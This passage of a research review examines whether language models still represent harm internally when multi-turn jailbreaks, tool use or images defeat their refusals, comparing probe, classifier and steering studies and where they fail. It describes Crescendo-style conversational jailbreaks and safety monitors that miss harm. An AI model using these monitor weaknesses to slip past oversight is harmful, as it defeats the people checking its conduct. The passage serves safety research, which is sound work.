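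Subramanian and colleagues reused Husieva and Alvarez's conversations and incidentally produced some outside evidence on explicitness. They ran two safety classifiers on 8,057 conversations that the original data labelled as harmful. Llama Guard 3 judged 11.5 percent of them unsafe and ShieldGemma 12.8 percent, but only 255 conversations were judged unsafe by both. If most of the conversations ended in blatantly harmful requests, the classifiers should have flagged far more. But a message can be more explicit than the ones before it and still not be explicit enough for a classifier to flag, and these classifiers may be poor at reading conversations.

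The benign conversations are a further problem because the test goals, unlike the training goals, aren't matched by topic. One harmful goal concerns altering financial records to get a bigger mortgage, while the benign ones include how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag and how to cite an author. Over several turns, conversations about such different things drift further apart in vocabulary, so a direction that responds to topic would separate them increasingly well. Differences in conversation length could also help separate them, as position and text length did in Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection tests. Husieva and Alvarez control for depth when they build their depth-matched direction, but not for differences in length between the harmful and benign conversations they test it on.

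### Other detectors find less in conversations

A study of two of the same models shows how much the benign comparison can matter. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector called GradSafe, which uses gradients instead of activations. It measures how the model's parameters would have to change to make "Sure" a likelier start to the reply, then compares that change with the typical one for openly harmful requests. The researchers scored only the user's messages, either one at a time, keeping the highest score, or all joined together. For benign examples they used 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The AUROCs were:

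| Harmful conversations | Model | Highest single message | All messages joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 537 written by people | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 149 successful ones generated with Crescendo | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.32 |

More history made detection worse in Llama and slightly better in Qwen, where it barely worked. For the generated conversations, single messages gave no information, and when the messages were joined, harmful conversations ranked below ordinary ones. Llama Guard did even worse on the generated conversations, with AUROCs of 0.14 to 0.19 when it read only the user's messages. Its low detection rate on Husieva and Alvarez's conversations is therefore weak evidence about how explicit those conversations are.

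The choice of benign examples affected the results as much as anything else. With three messages joined at a time, GradSafe reached 0.98 on the human-written conversations when Gemini generated the benign ones, but 0.76 when the benign ones were real. A threshold that flagged 9 percent of the generated benign conversations flagged 91 percent of the real ones. Husieva and Alvarez's benign conversations are also generated, so their AUROCs might well be lower with real ones.

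This doesn't refute their result, because GradSafe doesn't use the model's replies and a gradient can miss information that the activations contain. The reference gradient also comes from single requests, and it may suit Llama better than Qwen. But both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on conversations generated by Crescendo, and one found harm increasingly readable while the other found it undetectable. At the least, how readable the harm is depends heavily on the method.

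In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included conversations, and the benign examples included conversations written to resemble the harmful ones without becoming malicious. The probe they selected missed 26 percent of harmful conversations, compared with 9 percent of short harmful requests, and raised false alarms on 11 percent of the benign look-alikes. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over every token missed 63 percent of harmful conversations and 14 percent of short harmful requests. Averaging presumably dilutes the signal when only a small part of a conversation is harmful.

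Another probe missed only 5 percent of the harmful conversations but also flagged 75 percent of the look-alikes. So probes can detect harm in conversations from the activations, even with a demanding comparison, but less reliably than in short requests. The conversations in this dataset become explicitly malicious by the end, so the probes didn't have to detect harm that appears only when the messages are taken together.

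### The reply looks more benign as turns accumulate

The clearest conflict is with *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which examined the model's final reply instead of the user's last message. The researchers took a harmful reply from the end of a conversation and fed it back to the model word for word, first with only the message just before it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on up to the whole conversation. Because the reply stays the same, any change in its activations must come from the history.

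To interpret these activations, they trained a small neural network to label each token of a reply as harmful or benign, using replies to single requests, 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign. It was more than 99 percent accurate on new tokens, but they split the data by token, so parts of the same reply could appear in both training and testing, which probably inflated this figure. As they restored more of the conversation, the share of the final reply's tokens labelled harmful tended to fall. The largest drop usually came with the first added exchange. With the full history, the network rated the reply more benign than harmful.

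Variations of the experiment help narrow down the cause. Pasting the history into one user message gave nearly identical results, so it doesn't seem to matter whether the model takes the earlier replies to be its own. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the earlier ones raised the harmful share in some conversations but had much less effect in others, where the user's messages are presumably responsible. When the researchers replaced the history with an open statement of the goal, the same words consistently looked much more harmful.

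The main analysis uses five conversations, all written by hand with the Crescendo method. It covers Llama 3 8B and a version of that model with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts the model's output when its activations resemble those for harmful content. Results from the second model give some support to the classifier's verdict. In earlier tests, single-message attacks succeeded against it 3.8 percent of the time on average. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used automated conversations, they succeeded in 54 percent of attempts against it and 64 percent against the original model. Since circuit breakers respond to activations, this suggests that the activations during these replies differ from those for harmful single requests in a way that affects the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution, however, that their classifier may be detecting some other difference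 between conversations and single requests, rather than the model's own notion of harm.

### How both findings can hold

The simplest explanation for the different findings is that the two groups looked at different text. A model could recognize the harm in the user's request and still represent its own answer as harmless. Husieva and Alvarez note that the earlier work examined the reply, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found the harm signal in the instruction.

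The two groups also measured detection differently, which could produce the conflict even at the same token. Husieva and Alvarez measured how well harmful conversations rank above benign ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how often a harmful reply falls on the harmful side of a fixed boundary set using single exchanges. Suppose that in single exchanges harmful text scores 3 and benign text scores −2, with the boundary at 0. In long conversations the scores might be −1 and −7. The gap has grown from 5 to 6, so harmful conversations are at least as easy to distinguish if the spread of scores stays the same. But the harmful text now scores below 0, so the classifier labels it benign.

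Bullwinkel and colleagues had no benign conversations to compare, so they couldn't detect a general shift of this kind. Evidence from other papers is mixed. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which is designed to stop agents from leaking private data, reports that probes built for single messages don't carry over directly to conversations and have to account for how activations drift from turn to turn. But *ALTSTEER* (2026) found that placing one harmless exchange on a related topic before an openly harmful request barely changed a refusal-related signal, which was active for 93.0 percent of requests without the exchange and 89.5 percent with it. So a single extra exchange doesn't necessarily cause a large shift, at least when the final request is explicit and the signal is taken from the end of the input.

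### What the outcome direction can show

The weak alignment between the harm and outcome directions is the main support for the idea that these conversations affect refusal but leave recognition intact. However, the outcome direction tracks whether a conversation succeeded, not specifically whether the model refused. A language model graded each final reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a success. A conversation can fail because the model refused, or because its answer was vague or off the point. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge this in an appendix and say that results for this direction concern the success of the conversation, although they call it refusal-related in the main text.

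The way the directions were computed also gives reason to expect only weak alignment between the harm directions and the outcome direction. The successful and failed conversations all pursue harmful goals, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of the harm they share. The harm directions also come from the last token of the message, while the outcome direction comes from the closing marker, and the same concept may have somewhat different directions at different tokens.

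Noise lowers the similarity further. Let $r_1$ be the cosine similarity between two independent estimates of the first direction, and $r_2$ the same for the second. If the errors are independent, then roughly

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

If the true similarity were 0.6, with the harm direction measured well ($r_1 = 0.9$) and the outcome direction measured poorly ($r_2 = 0.3$), the measured similarity would be only about 0.31. Rodríguez and colleagues ruled out this problem for their chat and tool directions by building each one twice from separate halves of the data. Husieva and Alvarez report no such check, and their outcome direction varied more than their harm direction across conversation sets and models, which is a reason to suspect that noise lowered the similarity they measured.

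A high AUROC in late turns is still decent evidence that something related to harm is readable before the model gives its final answer, but it doesn't show whether the model doesn't refuse because the harm signal is weaker or because the threshold for refusal is higher. None of these studies tested whether changing the harm signal in a conversation would make the model refuse.

### An experiment that could decide

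A good test would start by pairing each harmful conversation with a benign twin that has the same setting and early messages. Subramanian and colleagues have built 516 such pairs. For each pair, researchers could record activations at the last user message and throughout the reply, adding the history one exchange at a time. They would build a separate harm direction for each position and report both twins' raw scores as well as the AUROC.

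If the reply's scores fell equally in both twins, the drift towards benign would be a general effect of long conversations. If they fell only in the harmful twin, while its last message could still be clearly distinguished from the benign twin's, the model would still be detecting harm in the request but no longer in its reply. If the last messages could be distinguished only when the harmful one stated the goal openly, the rise in late turns would mostly reflect explicit wording. Swapping histories and last messages between the twins would also give the four scores needed to tell whether the harm is in the message, the history or the combination.

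The next step would be to set the model's internal harm score at one token of the last message to the value it has when the goal is stated openly. If the model then refused, and an equally large change in a random direction didn't have the same effect, that would mean the conversation had prevented refusal at least partly by keeping the score low. If the model still complied, the cause would more likely be how later computation uses the score. But changing the score at one token could also miss information about harm that the model draws from elsewhere in the history, and the same could happen in an agent working through many tool calls.

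## What the measurements can show, and where the experiments disagree

Most of the experiments on tools, images and conversations measure how well harm can be read from the model's activations. Some also track a signal linked to refusal, and a few change a signal to see what the model does. None follows the harm signal all the way from the activations to the model's refusal.

| Study | Format | Was harm readable? | Did the refusal signal fall? | Intervention and result |
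|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | AgentHarm tasks with tools | Yes, AUROC 0.76–0.91 using a direction from chat | Harm scores fell, but no more than scores along random directions | Silencing neurons lowered the harm score; effect on refusal not measured |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tool requests in four regulated fields | Yes, in that low scores predicted unsafe calls (0.76–0.86) | Yes, in four of five models | Restoring the chat score stopped 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma |
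| Chen and colleagues | Workplace actions forbidden by a policy | Yes, 0.76–0.88 | Not measured | Pushing the judgment towards BLOCK hardly changed the preferred action |
| Sun and colleagues | Misuse tasks on a phone | Models recognised 60–97% when asked | "Safety neurons" were less active during execution | Boosting them made both models refuse over half of the tasks |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Harmful pictures | Often enough to trigger their correction | Not compared with text | Adding a text refusal direction raised refusals by 25–68 points |
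| Husieva and Alvarez | Conversations, user's latest message | Yes, more so in later turns | Not measured directly | None |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Conversations, model's reply | Less as the history grew | Not measured | Hiding earlier replies made the last one look more harmful in some conversations |

The interventions also differ in strength. Gupta and colleagues set a score back to its level in chat, which tests whether the lower score explains the unsafe calls. Sun and colleagues instead pushed the model towards refusal, as did D'Incà and colleagues. Their larger effects show that a model can still refuse in the new format, but a strong enough push might produce refusals even if a weak signal wasn't why the model had failed to refuse.

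### Why the two tool-call studies seem to disagree

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tools suppress a refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the harm signal survives but must be stronger before the model refuses. Although the signals have different names, both are measured along directions that contrast harmful with benign requests at the decision position. Scores along both directions fell with tools in most models.

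The two groups differ in what they compared the fall with. Gupta and colleagues tested whether it differed from zero. Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether it was larger than the shift along 400 random directions, using

$$d(u) = \frac{|\Delta \cdot u|}{s(u)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in activations between formats, $u$ is a direction of length one, and $s(u)$ is the spread of scores along $u$ within a format. The harm direction had a $d$ of 0.70 to 1.36, depending on the model, and the median random direction had 0.94 to 1.57. Tools change the activations so much that a shift of about one standard deviation is normal in almost any direction.

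Gupta and colleagues report t statistics for 96 pairs of requests. Dividing these by $\sqrt{96}$ gives the average fall in standard deviations across pairs, which is 0.99 in Command R, 0.57 in Qwen, 0.52 in Mistral and 0.41 in Gemma. These units aren't quite the same as those of $d$, but the falls don't look large compared with the random shifts. The falls are probably real, but they could still be a side effect of a general change in the model's state.

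The random-direction test ignores whether scores rise or fall. Scores fell in all seven dense models, and the chance of that would be 1 in 128 if the sign were random for each model. But the models come from only four families, and related models probably behave alike, so 1 in 16 is a fairer figure. This is weak evidence that tools lower harm scores rather than just change them.

One possible reason is that the harm direction partly reflects what the model is about to do. Where Rodríguez and colleagues could build both a harm direction and a refusal direction, the cosine similarity between the two was 76 to 97 percent of the maximum that noise allows. Scores along such a direction would be lower in any format where the model refuses less, so the decision to comply would cause the drop in scores rather than the reverse.

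Llama 3.1 70B is the only model in both studies, and the results for it largely agree. Gupta and colleagues found no clear fall, and Rodríguez and colleagues found a smaller fall than along most random directions. Both groups also found that the model's harm directions for chat and for tools were far apart, with cosine similarities of 0.21 and 0.26.

The other models differ more. Gupta and colleagues found similarities of 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen3 14B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 27B, so they describe tools as weakening a shared signal. Rodríguez and colleagues found only 0.22 and 0.25 in two Gemma 4 models. But the same two models reached 0.67 and 0.65 in their privacy scenarios, so the similarity depends on the requests as well as the model.

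Wording could also account for some of Gupta and colleagues' fall in scores, since their requests, unlike Rodríguez and colleagues', changed between formats.

Rodríguez and colleagues also report a result closer to Gupta and colleagues' account. They built a direction by comparing harmful requests that models refused with ones they carried out when tools were visible. Making tools visible moved scores along this direction most of the way from their level in chat to their level when the model was told to call tools. So the refusal-related state does change with the format. But they don't compare this change with changes along random directions, so it could be part of the same general shift.

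Together, the studies are evidence of a broad change in the model's internal state that includes lower harm scores. Calling this "suppression" seems too strong until someone shows that harm scores fall more than other scores do.

### Shifted scores and shifted thresholds

Even an exact measurement of the fall wouldn't show how much of the lost refusal it explains, because that depends on where zero is set, as in the earlier example with scores and thresholds. If tools lower a request's score by $\delta$ and raise the threshold by $\tau$, the margin between them shrinks by $\delta + \tau$, and refusal rates reveal only that sum.

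Centring the scores, which means subtracting each format's average, is one way of setting zero. In this example, the average request scores 1 in chat and 0 with tools:

| | Score in chat | Threshold in chat | Score with tools | Threshold with tools | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Score fell by 1, threshold rose by 3 |
| Centred scores | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Threshold rose by 4 |

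The margin goes from 2 to −2 in both rows. Centring makes the fall in the score appear as an extra rise in the threshold.

This matters for Rodríguez and colleagues' main figure, which plots refusal against harm score in each format. They centre activations to build one of their harm directions, because average activations differ more between chat and tools than between harmful and benign requests. But scores measured along that direction aren't automatically centred, and it's unclear from the figure's description whether the plotted scores are. They probably aren't, because the researchers point to a visible shift in scores between formats, and centring would have removed most of it.

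If the scores are raw, centring them would make the difference in thresholds larger, as in the example, so the finding that the threshold is higher with tools holds either way. But the further conclusion, that the gap reflects how the model converts harm into refusal "rather than a reduction in perceived harm", depends on whether the scores are raw or centred, because on raw scores part of the smaller margin comes from lower harm scores.

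The raw fall in scores is also sensitive to the exact angle of the harm direction. Suppose the chat and tool averages are 20 apart, and the harm direction has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the change from chat to tools. Scores then fall by 2. Tilting the harm direction by about six degrees would make it perpendicular to the change, and scores would not fall at all. The tilted direction would still have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, so it would separate harmful from benign requests almost equally well.

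A better measure is the distance between harmful and benign scores relative to their spread, which doesn't depend on where zero is. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, this distance is $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When each format is read along its own direction, Rodríguez and colleagues' AUROCs give a smaller distance with tools in all eight models. The reduction ranges from 9 percent in Gemma 4 12B to 38 percent in Ministral 3 8B. So the harm signal does seem to become somewhat weaker with tools.

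That weakening does little to explain which models stop refusing. The distance shrank by 11 percent in Qwen3 32B, where the refusal rate fell by 67 points, and by 38 percent in Ministral, where it fell by 27 points.

Patching works on the raw activations, so it can help divide the margin. In the example, raising the tool score from 3 to its chat value of 4 still leaves it below the threshold of 5, so the model complies. Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in four of their models, but their directions are doubtful and they did not test a random patch, so it is hard to interpret the remaining gap as a higher threshold.

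Rodríguez and colleagues also removed refusal directions at increasing strengths, using requests that the models refused in both formats. In every model where refusal broke down in both formats, it did so at lower strengths with tools than in chat. This is further evidence that the margin is smaller with tools. It can't show why, because a request close to the threshold is easier to push below it whether its score fell or the threshold rose.

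### What a probe may be reading

These calculations assume that the score measures harm, but a probe or direction could instead respond to a request's topic, its phrasing or the data set it came from.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word the same random label everywhere it appeared, then trained probes to predict the labels. The labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A small neural network probe did about as well as a linear one on real parts of speech, but it learned the random labels much better. Its accuracy on grammar was therefore weaker evidence that the model represents grammar. Researchers could test harm probes in a similar way by randomly labelling topics or tools "harmful" or "benign". A probe that learned those labels well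 could also be relying on topic or tool names when it predicts real harm.

A removal test checks whether the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property, removed the direction the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than guessing. They then compared the effect on the model's word predictions with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removing a single harm direction, as most of the refusal studies do, is a weaker test because other directions may carry the same information.

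In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers as harm probes on the last token's activations in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on requests from the same data sets as the training examples, but they detected only 0 to 43 percent of requests in two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests.

In Gemma 3 27B, one classifier flagged about 10 percent of ordinary instructions and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. A badly placed threshold can hide a good ranking, as with the workplace-policy probe, but here the ranking also failed, at least at the top, because the highest scores went to harmless requests. The training data may explain this. The classifier's harmful examples were questions and its benign examples were mostly instructions, so it could do well by treating questions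 as harmful. Many HarmBench requests are instructions, which that rule would miss.

Wang and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labelled 63 to 92 percent of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the classifiers correctly labelled 83 to 100 percent as harmless. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

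Much simpler methods did nearly as well on familiar data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate, and probes on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, reached 94 to 98 percent. So a high score on familiar data doesn't require any representation of harm.

When asked directly, three of the models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of requests correctly, including the harmful sets on which the probes had failed. A probe's failure, like its success, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model recognises harm.

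Wang and colleagues claim that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their experiments don't establish that, because their training data contained no harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Kale and Vishwanath greatly improved their prompt-injection probes by adding closely matched clean cases. The tool-call and workplace-policy studies also paired each harmful case with a benign one on the same subject, so differences between data sets are unlikely to explain their results, though differences in wording within a pair might.

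### Long inputs and the choice of token

How a probe combines scores across tokens can matter as much as its training data. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests among up to a million tokens of code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of the requests. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token input makes up only one part in 18,000 of the average, so the probe had little chance of detecting it.

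Scoring an input by its highest-scoring token avoids the dilution but produces more false alarms on long inputs. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, a 1,000-token input would trigger it 0.1 percent of the time and a 900,000-token input 59 percent of the time. One such probe caught all the long attacks, but it also flagged 44 percent of ordinary long inputs and 2 percent of short ones.

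The probe that the researchers selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed only 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1 percent of ordinary long inputs, despite training only on short inputs. It did much worse on harmful conversations, even though its training data included some. With another probe design, adding long inputs to the training data cut misses from 88 to 1 percent on long attacks but only from 36 to 29 percent on harmful conversations. Long inputs cause trouble mostly because they dilute the signal, while harm that develops over several messages seems to be a separate problem.

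Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, offer indirect evidence against the pessimism about probes. They used activations from the prompt and written reasoning of seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, while probes that took the maximum of each internal feature across tokens reached 0.925. Wang and colleagues read only the last token, which may explain some of their probes' failures, but it can't explain all of them, since the same token gave nearly perfect results on familiar data.

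Chrabąszcz and colleagues also ran the probe after every token and trained a second classifier on how the score changed, including its trend, volatility and final value. They tested 112 combinations of model, training set and test set. In the 34 where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. In Gemma 4 12B, a probe trained on one safety data set had an AUROC of 0.31 on another, which is worse than guessing. The second classifier reached 0.80 without training on the new set.

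So a probe that fails on new data may still contain useful information. But these results don't rule out that the probes rely on superficial patterns, because the tests used existing safety data sets and not harmless rewrites in the style of harmful requests. With 46 to 86 million parameters, the probes could also learn a good deal by themselves, so a control task would be especially useful. Finally, the probes predict harmful answers, and a model's activations may reveal what it is going to write without showing that it recognised the request as harmful.

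### Controls for a convincing study

Several existing studies have some of the necessary controls, but a convincing one would need to combine them:

- Each harmful request needs a benign twin with nearly the same wording, and both should appear unchanged in every format. The model should be able to fulfil them in text, so that it doesn't refuse in chat merely because it lacks a tool.
- The harm probe should beat a classifier that sees only words and length, on requests from a data set that neither has seen. It should also accept harmless rewrites that keep the style of harmful requests, and do poorly on a control task with random labels.
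- Researchers should report average raw scores for harmful and benign requests in each format, along with their spread and the AUROC, to separate a weaker harm signal from a general shift.
- Any fall along the harm direction needs a comparison with random directions, taking account of sign as well as size.
- Before patching a direction into another format, researchers should confirm that it controls refusal in chat with few side effects. They should then patch in both directions, putting chat scores into tool runs and tool scores into chat runs, and repeat this with random changes of the same size.
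- The outcome should include the actual tool calls, for benign requests as well as harmful ones.

Patching the harm score both ways between chat and tool use would test whether a fall in the score causes the model to stop refusing. If it does, restoring the higher score in requests with tools should bring back refusals, and imposing the lower score in chat should make the model comply. If neither change affects refusals more than a random change does, the lower score is probably a by-product, and the cause is more likely to lie in other activation directions or in how later layers use the signal.

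## Attempts to connect recognition to refusal

If a model internally represents the harm in a tool task but this signal doesn't trigger refusal, strengthening the connection between the two should restore refusal. Some safeguards can therefore also test this explanation. The most informative experiment would strengthen the connection using only text chats, then test the model with tools, images or long conversations. If refusal returned in a format not covered by the training, the model probably already had a usable harm signal in that format.

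The test needs benign requests in the new format, because a model that had only become more cautious would also refuse more. It also needs a comparison model trained on the same data without any attempt to strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal, because ordinary refusal training might transfer too. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the harm signal might be missing or the training might have strengthened a connection that the model uses only in chat.

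### How HARC works

HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling) is the closest existing safeguard to this design. Chua and colleagues compute harm and refusal directions in the prompt using Zhao and colleagues' method. They compute a second pair from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. In this pair, the harm direction is the difference between harmful and benign replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies.

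HARC trains up to four layers where the harm and refusal directions are far apart and each direction is similar in the prompt and the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most distinct in the late layers, and each is still similar in the prompt and the reply there. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two directions are well separated in the prompt through most of the network, but in the reply they have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27.

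Chua and colleagues also found that a jailbreak that hid the harm in the prompt produced a strong harm signal while the model wrote its harmful reply. They conclude that the model recognises what it is writing. But a direction built from harmful and benign replies may only respond to harmful words. They also plotted each type of attack at the token where its score peaked, which makes the signal look stronger.

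For a harmful training prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the activations and the prompt's harm and refusal directions. HARC penalises the model by

$$L = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty for harmless prompts is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, and the same terms apply to the reply. The rest of the objective rewards written refusals of harmful prompts and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless ones.

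Suppose a harmful prompt has a harm similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1. The penalty is 0.4, all of it from refusal, so training strengthens the refusal signal. If the two values were swapped, training would strengthen the harm signal instead. The formula doesn't make refusal depend on harm. HARC could therefore work partly by making harm easier for the model to recognize, so its success wouldn't show that connecting recognition to refusal was responsible.

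### What the coupling adds in text

The comparison model comes from the paper's ablations. Harmfulness below is a judge's average rating of replies to three jailbreaks, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5 7B, over-refusal |
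|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9 | 0.63 | 9.1 |
| Written refusals | 0.18 | 23.9 | 0.31 | 33.9 |
| Written refusals, harmless answers preserved | 0.23 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| The same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.12 | 3.9 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| Full HARC | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 2.6 |

Ordinary refusal training that preserved harmless answers accounts for about 70 percent of HARC's improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The coupling terms account for the rest and also reduce over-refusal. Average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed. HARC also greatly reduced harmfulness in two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but the larger Qwen model's refusal rate on a second set of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 15 percent.

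The jailbreaks differ in how much harm the model recognizes, so they provide a small test of whether the connection between recognition and refusal is missing. Requests hidden in code barely activated either signal in the prompt, and HARC reduced their harmfulness only from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen. We would expect such small reductions if the model recognized little harm that HARC could connect to refusal.

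Chua and colleagues attribute the weak result to a training signal that shrinks when an activation is nearly perpendicular to the harm and refusal directions. But the gradient of a cosine similarity has size

$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h, v) \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which, for a given length of $h$, is largest at a right angle. A likelier reason is that the training set contained none of these code prompts, and their activations resemble those of harmless prompts, whose harm and refusal scores HARC pushes down.

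The rewriting attack fits the missing-connection explanation less well. It suppressed the harm signal in Llama's prompt, yet coupling in the prompt alone cut the attack's harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.08, and training on written refusals alone cut it to 0.05. So this repair didn't require an intact harm signal in the prompt.

### What remains untested

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on ready-made text prompts, 100 for each of four attacks. They didn't test it on tool tasks, images or multi-turn conversations, so it is unknown whether HARC works where the transfer gap appears.

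Earlier results give some reason to doubt that HARC would carry over fully to tool requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models trained with HARC, Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm directions for chat and tool requests were far apart. A stronger signal along the chat direction may therefore have little effect on tool requests. The training also rewards written refusals, which don't always prevent a tool call. Transfer to images seems more plausible, since D'Incà and colleagues increased image refusals using a direction derived from text. In long conversations, the reply may provide a weaker signal, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that harmful replies looked more benign as the history grew.

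Running the HARC models and the models trained without coupling on AgentHarm would be a fairly easy test. If the missing part was the connection between recognition and refusal, the additional refusals should occur mainly for requests that already had high harm scores in the tool format before training.

### Text refusals that carry over to tool calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* includes a simpler transfer test. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers, none involving tools. They then gave each model a web-retrieval tool and a link, and asked it either to use the page for something harmful or to summarise it.

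Tool calls for harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo. These models still called the tool for 95 to 99 percent of the summaries. The other four runs had side effects. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer calls for benign requests, Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped making them, and Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated tool-call tokens.

The three successes match the earlier steering results, in which steering along a text refusal direction also reduced calls most in Mistral Nemo, then Hermes 3, then Llama 3.1 8B. Text training may transfer best in models where written refusal and tool use already share some control, but this evidence comes from only three models, each trained once. The summaries are also an easy benign test, because a model that had learned to avoid dangerous-sounding words would pass.

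### Steering an agent only when a probe fires

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene while the model is running, without changing its weights. They tested three open models as agents typing commands into a Linux terminal, on 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks. Before each action, a linear probe reads the last token's activations at a middle layer. If the probe predicts harm, the system steers that layer by adding a number to the ten dimensions that most influence the probe's prediction. A separate language model tries about eight steering strengths and keeps the output it rates best for safety and usefulness.

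On tasks absent from training, the probe classified 99 percent of steps correctly in Llama 3.1 8B, 97 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and 95 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The best outside monitor reached 96, 95 and 90 percent. The researchers chose the probe's layer using the same test steps, so its figures are probably slightly too high. Always answering "benign" would have scored 84 percent in Gemma.

The researchers labelled a step harmful if the agent's next output carried out an attack, and benign if the agent refused. The probe therefore learned to predict what the agent would do, so a high score here doesn't necessarily mean that the probe detects recognition. An agent that recognised an attack and was about to refuse should get a low score.

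The probe also flagged steps that came just before a harmful action, 12 of 13 in Llama and 30 of 31 in Qwen. But these sets contained no benign steps, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. The training data left out preparatory steps from malicious tasks, so the probe may have detected that the task was malicious without predicting the next action.

The next table shows what steering did, in percent. Broken output means that the agent repeated itself or stopped mid-sentence.

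| Model | Harmful actions, unprotected | Harmful actions, steered | Harmful actions, ten random dimensions | Broken output, steered | Benign tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 17 | 26 | 28 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 4 | 26 | 13 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 14 | not tested | 14 | 93 |

The last column covers benign tasks that the unprotected agent had completed, so with the full system the agent no longer completed 4 to 9 percent of them. Gupta and colleagues found a much larger loss of benign tool calls in some models with constant steering. Intervening only when a probe fires seems to be a considerable practical advantage.

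The result is a weak test of the connection between harm and refusal because random dimensions achieved 83 percent of the reduction in Llama and 75 percent in Qwen. The search over strengths may explain much of this. If each strength independently had a one-in-four chance of producing a harmless output, trying eight strengths would produce at least one harmless output 90 percent of the time. Some harmful actions may also have disappeared because the agent could no longer write a working command.

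In another test, the user's task was benign but the agent's environment contained malicious instructions. The probe didn't reliably fire, but when the researchers triggered the steering themselves, harmful actions in Qwen fell from 87 to 7 percent with no broken output. So the steering can work in cases the probe misses, but without a comparison to randomly chosen dimensions, it's unclear whether the chosen ones were responsible.

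### Training refusal on tool use directly

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on whole sequences of tool calls with a method called MOSAIC. The agent makes a plan, can write a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. Refusal is a tool, so the agent chooses it the same way as any other action. The agent attempts each training task four times. A language model compares the attempts in pairs, and those that win more comparisons get a higher reward. The agent can therefore get a higher reward for refusing immediately than for stopping after several unsafe steps.

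The researchers trained on one set of agent tasks and tested on others, including AgentHarm. The refusal rates below are percentages, and the last column gives the discrimination measure $d'$.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
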